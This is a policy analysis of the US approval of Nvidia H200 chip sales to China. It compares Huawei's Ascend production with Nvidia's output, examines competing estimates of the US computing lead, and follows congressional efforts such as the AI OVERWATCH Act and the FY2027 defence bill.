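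Officials considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to selling enough to overwhelm Huawei in its home market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). They favoured the H200 because they believed that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance, including CloudMatrix 384, and that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips.

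### Whether Huawei already had an equivalent

A single CloudMatrix system is comparable to a few hundred H200s. On paper, its 384 Ascend 910C chips do as much arithmetic as about 307 H200s and have as much memory bandwidth as 256. If each 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, as DeepSeek found, the system still matches about 230 H200s. A Chinese company that already had a CloudMatrix would therefore gain little from a few hundred H200s except better software.

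But Huawei can't build many CloudMatrix systems. Epoch AI expects it to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, enough for about 1,120 systems if Huawei used every chip in them. The same amount of arithmetic would require only 344,000 H200s.

McGuire makes the same objection with larger numbers. Even in his aggressive case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of its 8,192-chip SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks. He seems to have divided each company's total chip production by the number of chips in a system, so the comparison depends on system size. Huawei now lists a SuperPoD with at most 1,024 chips, and the same chips would make nearly 4,900 of those with no increase in computing power. Total computing power is a better measure, and it still supports McGuire's argument by a wide margin.

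Officials had therefore shown only that H200s would not give China a new capability. The sale could still make a large difference, because a country with 1,000 good systems gains a great deal from the equivalent of several thousand more.

### What the 18 months measured

The 18-month figure probably came from the H200's age. The chip began shipping in 2024, so by December 2025 American customers had been able to buy it for about a year and a half. That is a reasonable estimate of their head start in memory bandwidth, but their head start in processing power was about three years, because the H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, which came out in 2022.

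| Measure | When US buyers first got the H200's level | Head start, December 2025 | B300's advantage over the H200 | Head start, December 2026 | Rubin's advantage over the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power (TPP) | 2022 | About 3 years | 3.4 times | About 4 years | 8.8 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2024 | About 1.5 years | 1.7 times | About 2.5 years | 4 times |

The administration therefore understated the American head start in training, which depends mostly on arithmetic. The head start has also grown by a year since the approval, because the H200 hasn't changed and Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin.

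If the rule had allowed each chip to be sold to China 18 months after its release, Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, would have become eligible around the middle of 2026, and the B300 would have followed in early 2027. The January 2026 rule excludes both chips because its limits are fixed. Although officials used the 18 months to justify one sale, the chips China can buy under their rule will fall further behind the newest US chips each year unless officials revise it.

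The figure also covered only chips that Chinese companies buy. McGuire points out that US controls at the time let them rent American chips through cloud services. A Chinese developer renting Blackwell chips abroad was not 18 months behind, though it depended on a foreign cloud provider and could use only as many chips as it could find to rent.

The length of the US lead is also a poor guide to how much processing power a determined buyer can assemble. It takes 3.4 H200s to match the processing power of one B300, ignoring the extra networking and electricity. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, McGuire gives this as a reason the US had previously refused to sell older chips. With enough of them, a company can build a world-class data centre.

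### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Bloomberg four days after the announcement that the strategy was to take market share from Huawei by selling China "lagging" chips. Every customer who chose Nvidia would leave Huawei with less money for research and fewer developers finding faults in its CANN software.

Nvidia said in a statement quoted by TTNews that three years of "overbroad" export controls had "fueled America's foreign competitors" and cost US taxpayers billions of dollars. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese data-centre market at $50 billion in 2025. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expected the H200 to bring in about $10 billion a year, of which the US government's 25% share would be $2.5 billion.

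The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* rejects two further arguments for selling. One is that controls have already failed because Chinese chips are as good as American ones. The other is that the US must sell China vast quantities of chips to keep it "addicted" to American technology. These arguments are hard to reconcile. If Chinese chips were as good, only software would keep customers with Nvidia, and they could leave once CANN improved. The specifications indicate that Chinese chips are worse, which would give buyers a reason to stay with Nvidia but would also mean the controls haven't failed.

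Opponents of the sales doubt that China's dependence would last. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that an electricity supplier keeps control over supply and price, whereas a customer buys a chip once and can later run Chinese software on it. CNAS adds that American AI developers are already reducing their reliance on Nvidia's software. This is a good argument against the claim that sales create permanent dependence, but a weaker one against the claim that they slow Huawei down. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia when they can get it, and while they use Nvidia's CUDA software they do little to improve CANN, Huawei's alternative.

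Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Beijing buys American technology to learn from it and replace it. Liu also blames the US for changing course, saying that restrictions pushed China to become self-reliant and that relaxing them taught Beijing that Washington backs down under pressure. On this view, imposing controls and later lifting them combines the drawbacks of both policies, because China has already invested in replacements and now gets the chips as well.

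### Three million H200s

McGuire, who worked on the White House National Security Council under President Biden, made the best-known estimate on the other side. He estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more computing power that year than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The sale would supply China with 3 million H100-equivalents. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei makes a million 910Cs and a million Ascend 950s in 2026, or about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. In 2027 it makes 4 million 950s, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. With the H200s, China would therefore acquire about 4.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than twice what Huawei could make in 2027.

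Epoch AI's later estimates support this conclusion. They imply that Huawei will produce roughly 1.7–2.5 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it makes as many 960PRs that year as it planned to make 950PRs in 2026. That is less than the H200s alone would provide.

The comparison is between annual amounts. China could build up the same total by itself sooner than it could make that much in a single year. In the aggressive case, Huawei makes 3.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2027 together, so it would match the three million H200s by the end of 2027. On McGuire's median assumptions, it would have made only about 1.7 million by then.

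According to McGuire, if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally and each put its 750,000 in one data centre, each site would be nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, the largest data centre operating in December 2025. Chinese cloud companies could also start building abroad with the chips. US cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese counterparts, a difference McGuire attributes mainly to China's shortage of chips.

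The scenario's weak point is its figure of three million H200s. McGuire derived it from Nvidia's sales in China before the controls, when China provided 20–25% of the company's revenue. Three million H200s would be a modest share, about 9%, of the computing power that McGuire expected Nvidia to produce in 2026. But Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of $10 billion would pay for that many only if each chip cost about $3,300. At an illustrative price of $25,000, $10 billion would buy 400,000 chips, and three million would cost $75 billion, 50% more than Huang's figure for the whole Chinese market.

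The January 2026 rule, published a month after McGuire's analysis, also made the scenario almost impossible. It caps a company's exports of a product to China at half of what the company has shipped to US customers. Huang said Nvidia would make 4–5 million AI chips in 2025, double its 2024 production. About 20% of the 2025 chips were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025, and all its 2024 chips were Hoppers, it made at most 3.2 million Hoppers in the two years. Even if all of them had been H200s sold to US customers, the cap would have been 1.6 million. Many were H100s or H20s, or went to other countries, so the real cap was probably far lower.

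A smaller sale could still matter. Huawei's whole output in 2026 is worth about 880,000 H100-equivalents, so 400,000 H200s would add 45% to it.

### How much Huawei would have to lose

The dispute between Sacks and McGuire depends partly on displacement, meaning how many fewer Ascend chips Huawei would make because Nvidia had taken its customers. If Nvidia sold China 400,000 H200s, Huawei's output would have to fall by 45% for China to gain no computing power that year. If Nvidia sold three million, China would have 2.1 million H100-equivalents more than without the sale, even if Huawei made nothing.

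Huawei's output probably wouldn't fall much in the year of the sale. In September 2026 Huawei couldn't meet demand and was raising prices, so if some customers switched to Nvidia, others already waiting would buy the chips instead. Huawei would lose some of its pricing power before its sales volume fell.

The case for selling therefore has to rest on later years. If lower profits held Huawei's 2027 output at its 2026 level, China would have about 700,000 fewer H100-equivalents in McGuire's aggressive case. By the end of 2027, that reduction would outweigh the computing power China gained from buying 400,000 H200s, but not from buying three million. This assumption favours Sacks, because Huawei's growth depends more on memory and factory yields than on cash, and Beijing could replace the lost profits. According to TTNews, Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for the chip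 industry when Sacks spoke.

A large sale could also deprive American buyers of more computing power than China gained. Three million H200s contain 423 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, as much as 1.6 million B300s do. Those B300s would have a combined TPP equal to that of 5.3 million H100s. If memory limits Nvidia's production and both chips can use the same memory, the US would give up 5.3 million H100-equivalents to sell China 3 million. The January rule is meant to prevent this by forbidding exports that delay American orders.

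### Why the timing of AI progress matters

People who agree about chips can still disagree about the sale because they expect AI to develop at different speeds. In an issue brief, ICLE, a law and economics research centre, traces the case for controls to a prediction that transformative AI will arrive within two or three years. If so, a shortage of chips would limit how much AI China could run at the critical time, even if Chinese companies had copied the best models. If transformative AI takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own chips by then, and the US will have lost the sales for little benefit.

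The production forecasts mostly support both halves of this argument. Huawei is likely to make about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and less than 3% in 2028, so controls can have a large effect over two or three years. Forecasts for 2036 would depend on assumptions about Chinese lithography that nobody can estimate well.

Military risk makes the decision more urgent for some opponents of the sale. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that many US military leaders think Xi Jinping wants the capacity to invade Taiwan by 2027. Commercial competition in AI may continue for decades, but a conflict could come sooner, and China's military has been seeking Nvidia chips. The rule bans military users, as supporters of the sale can point out, but the ban is hard to enforce once a chip is in China, and extra H200s in civilian data centres could free other chips for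 military work.

### Whether controls prolong the lead

Nvidia's decline in China seems to support its warning. IDC's counts imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators there in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose by at most 270,000. Nvidia had already removed China's data-centre market from its forecasts by December 2025.

Huawei's growth can account for only about half of Nvidia's decline, although other Chinese designers grew too. More importantly, some of the lost sales resulted from Chinese policy rather than US controls, because Beijing told companies not to buy the H20 after Washington had cleared it. According to the Heritage Foundation, Huang accepted "at face value" Chinese leaders' statements that they wanted an open market in a September 2025 interview. Those statements are hard to reconcile with Beijing's treatment of the H20.

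Sacks and McGuire explain that treatment differently. "They're rejecting our chips," Sacks said on 12 December 2025, four days after the H200's approval, and he attributed this to China's desire for semiconductor independence and its support for Huawei. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. The Washington Examiner's account fits a mixture of the two, in which Beijing admits only the chips that Chinese companies can't replace. If that is right, the US can slow Huawei only by selling China chips much better than Huawei's, which would also add the most to China's computing power.

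Huawei's sales are better evidence for Nvidia's argument than Nvidia's losses are. More customers now use Ascend chips, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them. That gives Huawei revenue and practical experience it would have struggled to get if its customers could have bought unlimited Nvidia chips. But this hasn't yet helped Huawei narrow the gap with Nvidia's chips. Huawei's newest chip has a lower TPP than its predecessor, and the gap with Nvidia's best has grown to 17.5-fold.

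Manufacturing explains most of that result. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, foreign companies can't freely sell Huawei high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC can't make Huawei's logic chips. All three limits come from controls on what Huawei needs to build chips, not from controls on finished chips. There is strong evidence that restrictions on machines, memory and foundries have prolonged the US lead, but much less that refusing to sell finished chips has done so, though that refusal clearly reduces China's current computing power. The US could in principle sell H200s and still restrict SMIC's access to machines, or do the reverse.

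Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* makes a similar case based on production. It reports that China still depends on foreign lithography equipment and that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest chips this year, which together will have less than 1% of the computing capacity its US competitors produce. At 0.51 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal about 1.1% of the four main American designers' output in 2026. Including Huawei's other chips raises the figure to 2.6%. The paper's estimate is therefore a little low, but its argument doesn't depend on the difference.

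Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such gaps persist, citing Britain's failure to keep textile machinery to itself. But skilled workers could memorise the design of a spinning machine and take it abroad, whereas an EUV machine depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. Rival textile industries also took decades to develop. The example is good evidence against expecting a permanent lead, but it is little help in predicting the next five years.

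Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, before the US restricted AI chip sales to China, so those restrictions didn't start its chip programme, though they may have made it much larger. Nobody can also say how many Nvidia chips Beijing would have allowed in, or whether Huawei would have spent less on research if it had faced more competition at home. American limits on chips, American limits on chipmaking machines and memory, Chinese subsidies and Chinese purchasing rules all changed over the same few years. Because there is only one case to study, their effects can't be separated statistically.

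Sacks's argument would have looked much stronger if Beijing had let companies buy H200s freely for a long period and Huawei's orders, prices and software development had then declined. Beijing's reluctance to allow those purchases largely prevented that test.

### What happened after the approval

Deliveries fell far short of McGuire's scenario. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, which may include products other than the H200. Even if all of them were H200s, that is less than half the rate needed to reach three million in a year. In May Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, which suggests H200 sales were modest.

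The approval therefore did less harm than opponents feared and did less to weaken Huawei than supporters hoped. Both sides were predicting the results of large sales, so the outcome doesn't settle who was right about the policy.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Before then, a Chinese developer could use Nvidia's newest chips in another country without importing them.

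Offshore computing complicates both the controls and estimates of the lead. A count of chips inside China leaves out those rented abroad, so it understates the computing power available to Chinese developers. It also overstates the importance of H200 sales to a company that can rent something better abroad. If the government can enforce the November rule, the count will more accurately reflect the computing power these developers can use.

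### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the administration. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April. Its text divides chips into two groups:

- **Covered chips** need an individual licence for China. They include data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and less powerful ones that exceed limits on density, memory bandwidth or link speed. The memory limit is 1,400 GB/s, so the H20, at 4,000 GB/s, is covered.
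- **Restricted chips** can't get a licence at all. They include chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and smaller ones with a performance density of 21 or more.

The density test stops Nvidia from getting under the TPP limit of 21,000 by cutting Blackwell chips into smaller pieces. A quarter of a B300 would have a TPP of 13,500 but a density of at least 32. The H200's density is 19.4, so it stays just outside the restricted group. The bill also restricts any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which would stop companies from designing new chips to fall just below 21,000.

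The April text was much stricter on the H200 than these limits suggest. It would have cancelled existing licences and required the Commerce Department to deny new ones until two weeks after the department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the ban could have lasted as long as the department took to write it.

After that, the department would have had to certify that each sale would not harm the US advantage in total installed processing power. This is a better measure than a chip's age, but the bill didn't say how much harm was too much. As a rough illustration, American companies' 2026 output is 34 million H100-equivalents, about 28 times Chinese companies' output of about 1.2 million. Moving 500,000 H200s to China would reduce the ratio to about 20. An official could call that an adverse effect and refuse the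 licence, or decide that a 20-fold advantage leaves American leadership intact and grant it.

The strategy would have to cover much of what the two sides dispute. The April bill would require it to include China's chip production in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, a comparison with production by the US and its allies, and an estimate of what China could do with only its own chips. Officials would also have to determine whether China would reduce its own chipmaking efforts if it could buy American chips. They can gather evidence on this, but their answer would be a judgment about a hypothetical, made under intense political pressure.

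In June Representative Brian Mast proposed nearly the same text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment added a way for Congress to block a particular sale by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. This power is limited because the president can veto the resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him.

By July the measure had moved into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and its supporters had cut the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted in *Tech* (2026). In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the office presented the revised measure as writing Trump's January H200 rule into law. The office's summary lists the certifications on US supply, foundry capacity, end users and remote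 access, but not the one on installed processing power. Beijing denounced this and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

House leaders released the final text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 8 December 2026. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), McGuire says the bill would bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Companies would also need a licence to offer remote access to AI chips, which would give the policy behind the November rule a basis in law.

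The bill includes two other chip measures. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to combat smuggling. The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire says the final version is softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools. Given what limits Huawei, the MATCH Act could do more to prolong the lead than the ban on Blackwell sales.

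The House hadn't voted as of 9 December, but Congress was on track to pass the measures within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A similar attempt failed in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

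The Business Times attributes the bill's momentum to bipartisan criticism of Huang and to concerns about whether Nvidia had complied with export law. No new estimate of the lead seems to have changed lawmakers' minds. The April bill uses TPP limits but doesn't cite any estimate of the lead. Only the H200 approval was openly based on such estimates. Its 18 months was the age of a chip and is unrelated to the 18 months in the defence bill, which is how long a ban would last.

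If the ban takes effect in December 2026, it will run until about June 2028. By then the B200 will be three and a half years old. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028, with a TPP of about 56,000, compared with the B300's 54,000. Officials deciding whether to let the ban expire could therefore hear the same argument they heard about the H200, that Huawei already has a comparable chip. They would again need to ask how many of those chips Huawei can make.
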